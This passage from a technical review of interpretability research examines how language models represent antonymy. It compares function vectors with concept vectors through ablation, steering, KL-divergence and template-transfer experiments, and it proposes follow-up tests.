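Patching could also miss the concept heads if they help function-vector heads attend to the right tokens, such as the answers in the examples. In a corrupted prompt those answers no longer illustrate antonymy, so attending to them would not help. Patching all the concept heads at once would then fail too, and only removing them from clean prompts would show that they matter.

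### The ablation that would separate the hypotheses

The decisive experiment would remove each set of heads from clean antonym prompts, and then both sets together. Let $L(C)$ be the resulting loss when the concept heads are missing, measured as the fall in the log probability of the correct answer. Let $L(F)$ be the loss without the function-vector heads, and $L(C \cup F)$ the loss without either. The interaction is

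$$I = L(C \cup F) - L(C) - L(F)$$

The hypotheses predict different values, as these invented numbers show:

| Hypothesis | L(C) | L(F) | L(C ∪ F) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept heads detect, function-vector heads execute | 3 | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| Concept heads are a backup | 0 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| The model does not use the concept heads | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the two sets form a strict chain, removing the detectors does no further damage once the executors are gone. If one set backs up the other, removing both does more damage than the sum of the separate losses. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because it can't fall below zero, which could make two independent circuits look like a chain.

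Researchers should also record the outputs of the function-vector heads after removing the concept heads. If the relation disappears from those outputs, the function-vector heads depend on the concept heads. If it remains, that is evidence against the chain hypothesis, even if the model's answers get worse.

Heads that appear on both lists need separate treatment, because removing them damages both circuits. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable design for induction heads and function-vector heads. Before removing heads from either ranking, it excludes those in the top 2 per cent of the other. A similar experiment on concept heads would ideally also remove random heads from the same layers as a control.

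Removing a group of heads can also have no net effect because the heads' individual effects cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this in small Pythia models that had to infer a rule for labelling pairs of numbers. Wang selected candidate heads by how directly their outputs favoured or opposed the correct label, not by average indirect effect. In the smallest model, on one of two kinds of rule, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both left it almost unchanged. A group's role also depended on the task, since one group that opposed correct labels on a number task supported correct answers on antonym prompts. Therefore, even if removing all the concept heads left performance unchanged, the model could still be using them.

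*Causal Head Gating* (2025) describes a method that can look for such effects without the groups being chosen in advance. It learns an adjustable gate for every head and classifies heads as helpful, harmful or irrelevant to a task. Applying it to antonym prompts could show whether concept heads matter in combination, which single-head patching does not test.

### What group removal has found so far

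The closest experiment to date uses patterns instead of antonyms. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which follow the pattern AAABAAA and continue with "risk". They gave each head a concept score based on how consistently its outputs grouped prompts by pattern across English words, German words and symbols, in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. They then removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, in order of either concept score or causal score, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads.

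Removing causal heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did, with the largest gap when 12.5 per cent of all heads were removed. For concept heads, the largest gap was 20.7 points, at 19.5 per cent. In every model, removing concept heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, averaged over the first 30 per cent of heads removed. This is hard to reconcile with the statement on Opiełka and colleagues' conference poster that abstract representations "are not the ones driving" performance. Concept heads seem to matter for this task, though less than causal heads.

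The result has other possible explanations. The random heads came from all layers, while concept heads may be concentrated in layers where removing any heads badly hurts performance. Lists this long probably also share many heads. In the seven-relation study, 39 of the top 100 heads in Qwen 2.5 7B were on both lists, and those 100 were only 13 per cent of the model's heads. Pinier and colleagues did not remove the concept heads separately from the heads on both lists, or test the two sets together, so we can't tell detection from backup using their figures.

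They did run the relevant test on another set of heads, removing 130 heads in Llama 3.1 70B that attend mainly to repeated symbols and examining the outputs of concept heads in later layers. The model's accuracy fell from 70.5 to 65.0 per cent, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the concept heads every time, and their consistency across formats rose from 0.40 to 0.43. The repetition heads therefore help the model answer, but the concept heads can represent the pattern without them.

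*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests the order of two stages in a similar way. The researchers extracted a function vector for the pattern ABA from 29 heads in Gemma 2 2B, selected with a permutation test. Adding the vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent. Disabling nine heads that retrieve the answer reduced this to 13 per cent, while disabling seven heads that infer the pattern instead reduced it only to 65 per cent. The vector can thus replace much of what the pattern-inferring heads do, but it still depends on the retrieval heads to produce an answer.

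No published study appears to have run the equivalent test for antonymy. If concept heads detect the relation and function-vector heads execute it, adding an antonym function vector should restore the answer after the concept heads are removed, but adding a concept vector should do little after the function-vector heads are removed.

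## Steering experiments with function vectors and concept vectors

Patching one concept head at a time did almost nothing to restore the right answer. Steering is an easier test because researchers add up the outputs of several heads, scale the sum, and add it to a prompt that already contains examples of the relation. In this test, Opiełka and colleagues found that concept vectors do change a model's answers.

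### The intervention and the test prompts

To steer a model at layer ℓ, the researchers change the residual stream at the last token:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The later layers then run as usual. In 2026, the researchers averaged function vectors and concept vectors over 50 antonym prompts in each of three formats (English, French and multiple-choice). This gave them three steering vectors of each kind. They added all six to the same English test prompts, none of which they had used to make the vectors.

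The test is called AmbiguousICL. Each prompt mixes examples of two tasks, so the query has two reasonable answers. Here is a prompt from the 2025 paper, and one from Opiełka and colleagues' conference poster that shows the 2026 design, with arrows in place of the original labels and punctuation:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | indoor → outdoor | rich → poor |
| | noise → bruit | pretty → ugly |
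| | western → eastern | funny → boring |
| | add → ajouter | fast → rapide |
| | abstract → abstrait | strong → fort |
| Query | export → | start → |
| Antonym | import | end |
| French translation | exporter | début |

The 2025 prompts mixed the tasks in random order and had ten examples in the actual experiment. The 2026 prompts have three examples of the relation under study, followed by two of translation into French. Without steering, models tend to continue with translation, and the aim is to bring them back to the first relation. The researchers measure the change in the probability of the right answer $y$ for that relation,

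$$\Delta P = P_{\text{after}}(y) - P_{\text{before}}(y)$$

and average it over 100 prompts per relation. Because the competing answer is in French, anything in the vector that favours French works against the antonym. The test is therefore sensitive to language as well as to the relation.

Opiełka and colleagues chose the strength $\alpha$ and the number of heads for each model by testing strengths from 1 to 15 and from 1 to 50 heads on antonym prompts. They kept the combination with the largest average effect across the three formats. The best strength was 15 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 10 for the other three models. The vectors combined five heads in each of the two large models and three in the smaller Qwen model, while the smaller Llama model used the output of a single head. Since 15 was the highest strength they tried, a higher one might have worked better in Qwen 2.5 72B. Averaging over formats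 also favours settings that work across all three, which may suit concept vectors better than function vectors.

### Steering the answer to "salty"

The 2026 paper gives an example from Llama 3.1 70B with the query "salty". Without steering, the model assigns a probability of 49 per cent to "sa", the first token of the French *salé*, and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose the most, in percentage points, when the researchers added each antonym vector.

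| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean "sweet". If so, the function vector from French prompts made the model give an antonym, but in French. It fails the test only because the test counts only the English word as correct. For this pair of formats, the function vector seems to transfer both the antonym relation and the language of the prompts.

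The multiple-choice function vector is harder to interpret. It comes from prompts that already end in an opening bracket, so the correct next token is a letter. Yet the vector raises the probability of the bracket itself, and hardly raises that of any letter. It may encode that the prompt is multiple-choice, which would lead later layers to predict a bracket. It could also encode antonymy without this showing in the output, because the model puts so much probability on the bracket that little is left for any word. One could check by excluding the bracket and seeing which of the remaining words the vector makes more likely.

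The concept vectors from every source raise the same English words, but the multiple-choice one raises "sweet" by 14 points less than the English one. The concept vectors and the English function vector also raise "taste" slightly. "Taste" is related to "salty" but isn't its opposite, so part of the effect may come from association.

Across relations and models, English function vectors produced the largest gains. Among vectors from the other two formats, concept vectors more often kept a positive effect, while function vectors frequently lost theirs, especially when they came from multiple choice. For some relations and models, though, the function vectors also kept a positive effect.

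### Comparing the whole distribution

A vector from French prompts could raise the right answer as much as one from English prompts and still change the other words differently. To compare all the possible next tokens, Opiełka and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $q$ is the model's distribution after steering with the English vector, and $p$ is its distribution after steering with the French or multiple-choice vector. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers calculated it at the five layers where the English vector worked best, then averaged it over layers and prompts.

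The "salty" results give a sense of the scale. Sort all tokens into "sweet" and everything else. With the concept vectors, "sweet" ends up at 0.51 from English and 0.37 from multiple choice, so

$$0.37 \ln \frac{0.37}{0.51} + 0.63 \ln \frac{0.63}{0.49} \approx 0.04$$

For the function vectors, sort the tokens into the opening bracket and everything else. The bracket has a probability of at least 0.53 with the multiple-choice vector. If it had 0.01 with the English vector, the divergence would be

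$$0.53 \ln \frac{0.53}{0.01} + 0.47 \ln \frac{0.47}{0.99} \approx 1.75$$

(Sorting tokens into groups can only lower the divergence, so the full values are at least this large.)

Concept vectors had lower divergence than function vectors across the models, and the gap was larger for multiple choice than for French. But a vector with no effect would have a divergence of 0, the best possible score, whatever prompts it came from. Concept vectors have weaker effects on average, which explains some of their advantage. It can't explain all of it, because the two English vectors in the "salty" example are almost equally strong. A fairer comparison would adjust $\alpha$ separately for each kind of vector until the English versions had the same $\Delta P$, and then compare the divergences.

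### What the vectors carry about language

To see how general the French effect is, Opiełka and colleagues measured how much more likely each vector made the French version of the right answer. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts made it substantially more likely, while concept vectors had almost no effect. In the two smaller models, both kinds of vector had a negligible effect.

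Function vectors from Spanish prompts boosted French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. The researchers conclude that the vectors carry a general signal for translation or a foreign language. The test prompt would then determine the language, since French is the only foreign language in it. This is also a reason not to take "equivariance" too literally as a description of function vectors, because Spanish vectors should favour Spanish words if a vector always reproduced the language it came from.

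Concept vectors raised English antonyms from every source, which leaves open whether they encode antonymy in general or only English antonymy. The researchers therefore ran AmbiguousICL in Spanish, with translation into English as the competing task. One of the prompts was:

final → inicial, inmaduro → madura, norte → sur, descendiente → descendant, probablemente → probable, vivo →

The right answer is *muerto* ("dead"), while a translation would be "alive". Concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely. If they encoded "English antonym", they should have made "dead" more likely instead. Both kinds of vector had smaller effects than in the English version, but concept vectors again had the lower KL divergence. Opiełka and colleagues infer that a concept vector makes the antonym task more likely, while the rest of the prompt determines the language.

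Another explanation fits the results of both versions. The competing task is always translation, so a vector that only made the model less likely to translate would also make the antonym more likely, whatever the language of the query. Adding the concept vector for synonyms or past tenses to the same antonym prompts would test this. If those vectors made antonyms more likely by as much as the antonym vector does, the effect would have little to do with antonymy.

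### Starting a task and strengthening one

The two kinds of vector differ most when the prompt has no examples. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in 2025 on both Llama models:

| Model | Function vector (%) | Concept vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 2 |

The comparison was uneven because the function vectors in that study combined many more attention heads than the concept vectors. But in a 2026 experiment that used the same number of heads for both, concept vectors also had minimal effect when the prompt contained no examples.

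The 2026 paper proposes that function vectors can "instantiate" a task, while concept vectors can only "modulate" one that is already in the prompt. The claim about function vectors agrees with Todd and colleagues, who described a function vector as a trigger for a procedure that the model carries out. The claim about concept vectors would explain why they work in AmbiguousICL, where the prompt includes antonym examples but the model favors translation, and fail when the model sees only one word.

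The "salty" example suggests that function vectors and concept vectors differ in kind and not only in strength, although it is only one query. Probabilities near zero are hard to raise, so a push that works well in one prompt may do little in another. We can measure the push by the change in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The English concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" from 2 to 51 per cent, a change of 3.9, and the English function vector raised it to 58 per cent, a change of 4.2. If we assume, purely for illustration, that "sweet" starts at 0.1 per cent in a prompt without examples, the same pushes would raise it to only about 5 and 6 per cent. This would explain why the concept vector fails without examples, but not why the function vector succeeds. On these figures, the function vector must do something in that setting beyond the push we see in the ambiguous prompt.

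In 2025, the researchers explained the gap differently, saying that function vectors contain details of the task that the model needs to produce a correct output, such as answering with a single word. A prompt with examples would supply those details. Corrupted prompts, which keep the format but not the relation, could help distinguish the two explanations. Concept vectors should work there if they lack only the details, but fail if they need an existing antonym signal to strengthen. The patching experiments came close to this test. Inserting single concept heads into corrupted prompts had little effect, which favours the second explanation. But patching used one head at its normal strength, while the steering experiments used up to five heads at 10 or 15 times theirs. Nobody seems to have added the scaled vector to corrupted prompts.

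It is also unclear how a vector could strengthen a task without being able to start it. The vector might make later attention heads attend more to the antonym examples, which would have no effect when the prompt contains no examples. Measuring attention to the antonym pairs before and after steering would show whether it increases.

### Why multiple-choice concept vectors worked only in 2026

In 2025, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts barely moved performance above the baseline, and nor did function vectors. In 2026, the multiple-choice concept vectors did steer. Opiełka and colleagues changed several parts of the method in between:

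| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in each test prompt | 10, in random order | 5, with translation last |
| Relations used to choose the heads | 3 | 7 |
| Heads in each concept vector | 3 | 1, 3 or 5 |
| α for concept vectors | 10 | 10 or 15 |
| Vectors used to tune the settings | English only, to choose the layer | All three formats, to choose α and the number of heads |
| Examples in multiple-choice source prompts | 5 | 3 |
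| Main measure | Task performance | Change in probability |

Tuning is a likely cause of the difference between the two studies' results. In 2025, the researchers picked the layer where English concept vectors worked best (layer 14 in the 8B model and layer 31 in the 70B) and used it for all three formats. In 2026, they picked settings that also worked for multiple choice, and plotted the results at every layer. The measure may matter too, because the probability of an antonym can rise substantially before it becomes the top answer. Using seven relations to choose attention heads could also have selected heads that depend less on format. Steering strength is an unlikely explanation, since $\alpha$ was 10 for the Llama models in both studies. So is the number of examples in the source prompts, since the 2026 prompts had fewer, which should have made the vectors worse. Experiments that change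 one setting at a time would be needed to show which of these made the difference.

The tuning also affects the 2025 comparison between the two kinds of vector. The researchers chose the layer for adding concept vectors based on performance on AmbiguousICL itself, but added function vectors a third of the way through the model, as Todd and colleagues had recommended. Concept vectors beat function vectors when both came from French prompts, and some of that advantage may come from this tuning.

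The 2025 paper suggested that steering failed because the vectors were not similar enough. Concept vectors had a mean cosine of 0.8 between languages, which was apparently enough for steering, and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, which was not. Geometry makes this explanation doubtful. If the vectors have equal length, taken as 1, ten times the French vector has a component of 8 along the English one, and ten times the multiple-choice vector has a component of 7. If that component produced the steering effect, the effect would have to collapse between 8 and 7. The part of the scaled multiple-choice vector that is perpendicular to the English one might instead interfere, but its length is $10\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2} \approx 7.1$, compared with 6 for French, which isn't a large difference either.

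However, steering may have sharp thresholds. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured how later layers spread nearby activations apart or draw them together. They found that activations from ordinary text lie in separate "basins", where the layers pull small disturbances back. On their account, steering works when it moves an activation into another basin. If so, a push that falls just short of the boundary would have much less effect than one that crosses it. They studied refusals and the choice of output language, not function vectors or concept vectors.

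### Whether the model normally uses what steers it

In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues concluded that models use the information in concept vectors, because adding the vectors changed the models' behaviour. However, in an ordinary antonym prompt, the concept heads already contribute about $1v$ to the residual stream, and steering with $\alpha = 10$ raises this to about $11v$ once the heads have run. The experiment therefore shows that $11v$ has a different effect from $1v$. It doesn't establish that models normally use the vectors, which would require showing that $1v$ has a different effect from none.

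A vector can steer a model even if it contributes nothing in a normal run. Suppose that a later layer responds to the strength $s$ of the antonym signal by computing $\max(0, s - 5)$. At the normal strength of 1, the result is 0. If steering raises the strength to 11, the result is 6. The 2026 search included $\alpha = 1$, but the best value was at least 10 in every model.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how unnatural such large vectors are. They used function vectors in two of the models that Opiełka and colleagues studied, with similar settings. In Qwen 2.5 7B, they used three heads and a coefficient of 15 for past tenses, and in Llama 3.1 8B, one head and a coefficient of 10 for translation into Spanish. They ran each prompt once with correct examples and once with shuffled ones, and measured how far apart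 the two residual streams were at the layer where they steered. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

The next experiments tested several changes to the shuffled prompts. A score of 1 in the table means a change at a given layer helped produce the right answer as much as copying in the last token's state from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one.

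| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Add it at the size of the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Copy in the state from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add another task's function vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Add a random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

At its natural size, the function vector has almost no effect. This is weaker evidence against function vectors than it seems, because the researchers steered at layers 7 and 8, while the heads they used are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. Those heads haven't run by layer 7, so the state from the correct prompt can't contain what they add. When Hendel and colleagues transplanted whole states at a single, well-chosen layer, models kept most of their accuracy. The steering results show that steering need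 not recreate a state the model normally reaches at that layer, but they don't rule out such a state at a later layer.

The controls with equally long vectors are more troubling for AmbiguousICL. In Llama, only the right function vector helped, but in Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well. A gain in the right answer therefore doesn't prove that the vector encodes the right task. Shih and colleagues tested only one task in each model, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or the task. Still, their result is a good reason to add concept vectors for other relations to the antonym prompts.

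They also tested whether a function vector creates a task state that persists without it. They added the vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, subtracting it early removed the task-specific effect, even after several layers had processed the steered state. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. The model therefore doesn't seem to convert the vector quickly into a lasting representation of the task.

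The basins that Finlayson and colleagues describe suggest a more favourable reading of large values of $\alpha$. If later layers correct small disturbances, even a vector that represents something the model uses might need a large $\alpha$ to show an effect. When they moved the activation at a single token into a "refusal" basin, a Llama model refused a harmless request, and activations from its natural refusals fell in the same basin. A large push can therefore move an activation into a region the model also reaches without steering. Comparing the steered activations with those from ordinary antonym prompts could show whether a concept vector at ten times its normal size does this too.

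Steering might also work through a route the model never normally takes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that common interventions push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that activate dormant pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for signs of this in four models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure reached about 30 per cent for one method, which the researchers had deliberately barred from using the most natural directions. These rates are reassuring about ordinary interventions, but the test misses unusual combinations of neurons that each stay within range, and it didn't cover vectors at 10 or 15 times their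 normal size.

A vector can have a real causal effect on a model's answers without representing the intended relation. *The Imposters Among Us*, a forum post, describes function vectors for moving a month forward by a fixed number, such as March to June. When the source prompts used only four different months, the vector still raised average accuracy from 8 to 26 per cent. But 95 per cent of its answers were a month next to the query, whatever the intended shift. Accuracy rose because an adjacent month is correct, or nearly correct, for a few of the shifts. The antonym prompts contain far more varied words, so the same failure is less likely there. The lists of tokens that gained probability, as in the "salty" example, are also a better check on what a vector does than an average of $\Delta P$.

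Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* examined vectors that steer Gemma 2 2B towards 950 concepts. Shukla used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large set of more interpretable features, and found the target concept's own feature among a vector's top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. Unlike these vectors, concept vectors have separate evidence, from RSA, that they represent the relation. However, evidence is lacking that the model acts on that representation at its normal strength.

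Shih and colleagues give an example of such evidence. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then edited the model's internal record of the state without changing the written text. In 80 to 91 per cent of cases, the model applied the next move to the edited state, and changing the move changed the result accordingly. Random edits of the same kind worked about 2 per cent of the time. The edit was an ordinary difference between two states, without tenfold scaling.

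For antonymy, a simple counterpart would be to subtract the concept vector once ($\alpha = -1$) from the model's activations on ordinary antonym prompts, after the concept heads have run. This removes roughly what the heads normally add. If the model then gave fewer antonyms, and subtracting another relation's concept vector reduced them less, that would be evidence that the model normally uses the antonymy vector. Steering at ten times the strength can't provide this evidence.

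## Transfer of function vectors across templates and instructions

Function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are nearly perpendicular, but this is evidence against a shared concept of antonymy only if two vectors must point the same way to represent it. Researchers who reworded prompts, replaced examples with instructions or changed the extraction method have found vectors that point in different directions but have much the same effect.

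### How different directions can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. When a steering vector $v$ is small, the change in the model's output scores is roughly

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how each output score responds to small changes in the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so adding $v_0$ to the steering vector makes no difference.

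Suppose an activation has two dimensions and the output depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is (1 − 25)/26 ≈ −0.92.

It is less clear how many such inert directions a real model has. $J$ depends on the prompt, so a direction that makes no difference after "hot" may matter after "clean". Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number from activations instead of $J$, and found that activations on 200 prompts varied mostly along 57 to 139 directions. But 200 prompts can't span more than 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, even if later layers use the others. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions estimated from activations match those from $J$.

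They also steered two models towards five traits, including formality and politeness, using vectors from two extraction methods. The cosines between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet classifier scores for the resulting text differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This comparison doesn't include unsteered text, so the scores would also be similar if both vectors barely changed the trait.

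Their test on output scores supports the opposite conclusion. They added a random perpendicular vector of the same length to each steering vector. In Qwen 2.5 3B, this moved the scores nearly as far as the steering vector itself had (41 units against 44 for formality). So the perpendicular vector did affect the output, even if it hardly affected the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved Qwen's scores 1.37 to 1.50 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector did. But the ratio should be about √2 ≈ 1.41 if the two vectors are unrelated and have equally large effects.

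We therefore distinguish invariance of direction from invariance of effect. Let $v_\varphi$ be the antonym vector from format $\varphi$. Its direction is invariant if the vectors from all formats are parallel. Its effect is invariant if $F(h + \alpha v_\varphi)$, the output after adding the vector to an activation $h$ with strength $\alpha$, is the same for every $\varphi$. Parallel vectors of equal length have the same effect, but vectors can also have the same effect without being parallel. The measured similarity of two effects also depends on whether researchers compare one trait of the output, the accuracy of the answer, or every output score.

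### Antonyms in eight templates

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether a function vector still works when the prompt is worded differently. The study covers 12 tasks in six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task has eight templates. Those for antonyms include "The opposite of big is", "antonym(big) =" and "What word means the opposite of big?" Taking a vector from one template and adding it to another gives 8 × 7 = 56 transfer pairs per task and model, or 4,032 in total.

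Nadaf's function vectors are not sums of head outputs. They are differences between two averages of the residual stream at the last token:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with examples}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without examples}}$$

Each average covers the same 15 query words in the same template. Nadaf added the vector to new prompts without examples and reported accuracy at the best layer and strength. These are the results for antonyms when the vector and the test prompts share a template:

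| Model | No examples (%) | Five examples (%) | Vector, no examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 76 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56 | 86 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59 | 68 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 63 | 68 | 88 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 68 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2 | 66 | 78 |

Changing the template made almost no difference for antonyms. In the base Llama model, accuracy was 73.8 per cent on the same template and 74.4 per cent on average across templates. Accuracy fell by 10 points for past tenses and by 18 for translation into Spanish, the largest drop. Transfer between templates of similar style, such as two questions, was no better than transfer between different styles. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on the wording.

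For antonyms, that conclusion is stronger than the test supports. In every template, the prompts with and without examples both contain "opposite" or "antonym", so subtracting one average from the other may remove much of what the model encodes about antonymy. The remainder could be little more than a signal to answer immediately with a single word, which would transfer well between templates without being specific to antonyms.

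One could test this by adding the antonym vector to "A synonym for big is" and seeing whether the model answers "small". Todd and colleagues' antonym vector passed a similar test, but they extracted it from prompts that didn't name the relation.

### Cosine similarity as a predictor

Nadaf found that the cosine between two templates' vectors added little to predictions of how well one would transfer to the other, though pairs with a higher cosine should transfer better if vectors had to be parallel to have the same effect. The task alone explained between 40 and 59 per cent of the variance in transfer accuracy, depending on the model, and adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. A vector's accuracy on its own template was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on the others.

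The increase is small partly because one slope was used for all 12 tasks. In the base Llama model, cosine and transfer had a correlation of +0.28 for capitalisation and −0.35 for naming a word's first letter, and opposite trends like these cancel out. For antonyms, the correlation was positive in all five models with published figures, ranging from 0.05 to 0.34. At 0.34, cosine accounts for about 12 per cent of the variance in antonym transfer, which is modest but well above 1.1 per cent.

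The antonym vectors may also have been too similar to test transfer rigorously. Nadaf reports that one component explains 72 per cent of the variance among the eight templates' vectors, averaged over the models, and interprets this as a shared direction. That interpretation is valid only if the analysis didn't subtract the mean vector first. If it did, the figure describes only how the vectors differ. If the vectors do share a direction, their success on new templates is weak evidence about whether nearly perpendicular vectors would transfer.

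### Steering without a readable answer

The logit lens is a way to read words from the middle of a network. It treats an intermediate layer as though it were the last, and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if its first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, and a task as readable if the answers to more than 10 per cent of its queries were readable at some layer. Nadaf applied the same 10 per cent threshold to steering accuracy.

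In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model that Nadaf tested, steering worked although the answer was not readable at any layer. In the base Llama model, for example, the best vector for capital cities reached 88 per cent accuracy, while the logit lens found the right city for at most 6 per cent of countries. Nadaf had expected to find the opposite, tasks with readable answers on which steering failed, but only three combinations showed this. Antonyms were both steerable and readable in all six models.

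The gap is less surprising given that Nadaf applied the logit lens to unsteered prompts. Without steering, the base Llama model named the right capital only 8 per cent of the time, and there is little reason to expect an answer the model won't give to be readable in its activations.

A second test applied the logit lens after steering, and at most 8 per cent of capitals were readable. But at the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual scores for the next token, so a capital that the steered model named immediately should be readable there. Part of the gap between the steering and lens results probably comes from the scoring, since Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens covers only the first.

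Nadaf also tried stronger decoders. Rescaling and shifting each coordinate before applying the output matrix made almost no difference, but this can't correct for a rotation of the whole space. A small neural network trained to read the answers succeeded in five of the ten cases. Nadaf trained control networks on shuffled answers, which showed that an apparent success on the colours of objects was false. The real network had the right colour among its top ten guesses over 80 per cent of the time, but the control did at least as well by learning which colours were common.

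The more useful result for antonymy is that, in the base Llama model, the antonym vector worked best when added around layer 11 of 32, while answers generally became readable only in the last third of the network. This fits the idea that the vector is a task signal that later layers act on. Decoding Nadaf's vectors directly also gave mostly unrelated words, as Todd and colleagues had found for some of theirs.

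### Reconciling template transfer with perpendicular vectors

Opiełka and colleagues compared function vectors across languages and between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, none of which named the relation. Nadaf's templates are all in English, name the task and ask for a short answer, and none is multiple-choice. Todd and colleagues' template tests also used only open-ended prompts, so neither study rules out much weaker transfer between the two formats.

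The extraction method could matter just as much. Sums of head outputs from different formats can be nearly perpendicular even when they share the same relation component, if their format components are large. Nadaf's method removes the format component by subtracting the activations for a prompt in the same format without examples. If that prompt contained no information about the relation, only the shared relation component would remain, and the cosine between formats would be 1.

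One could test this with open-ended and multiple-choice antonym prompts that don't name the relation. For each format, one would take the mean activation on these prompts and subtract the mean activation on prompts in the same format whose examples follow no consistent relation. If the two differences were still nearly perpendicular, that would be much better evidence against a shared direction than the function vectors provide.

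### Function vectors from instructions

A prompt can also specify a task without examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, had a large Llama model write instructions for them, and kept the five instructions that worked best for each task.

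Selecting heads by patching also required prompts without the task, so they replaced each instruction with a passage from Wikipedia, a string of tokens about as probable as the instruction, or an instruction for a different task. They then summed the outputs of the 20 heads with the largest average effect.

In the best models, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20 per cent to above 50. But these vectors came largely from different heads than the example-based vectors did. The two lists of 20 heads had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, both before and after instruction tuning. Two random lists in the 8B model would share about 0.4 heads on average, a tenth of the observed overlap.

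Some of the difference between the lists may come from the corrupted prompts. Shuffled examples still show what kind of answer to give, such as a single French word, but a passage from Wikipedia doesn't. Supplying the form of the answer can therefore raise a head's patching score in the instruction experiment, but much less in the example experiment.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using heads selected with one kind of prompt (instructions or examples) and activations from the other. These worked less well than the ordinary vectors, but in most comparisons the heads selected with instructions remained fairly useful when their activations came from examples. The reverse combination usually lost more accuracy. Heads that mattered for neither kind of prompt gave no improvement. Instruction heads therefore seem to carry some information about the task even when the model infers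 it from examples.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they contain complementary information. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models and tests, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use partly overlapping mechanisms, though they note that their method can't rule out a common representation.

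### The same average effect, but on different questions

The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compares vectors from seven kinds of prompt for 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat. It does not cover antonymy. Each vector is the mean difference between activations on prompts that show a behaviour and on prompts that show its opposite. The seven kinds differ in whether they include an instruction, five examples, or the answer at the end.

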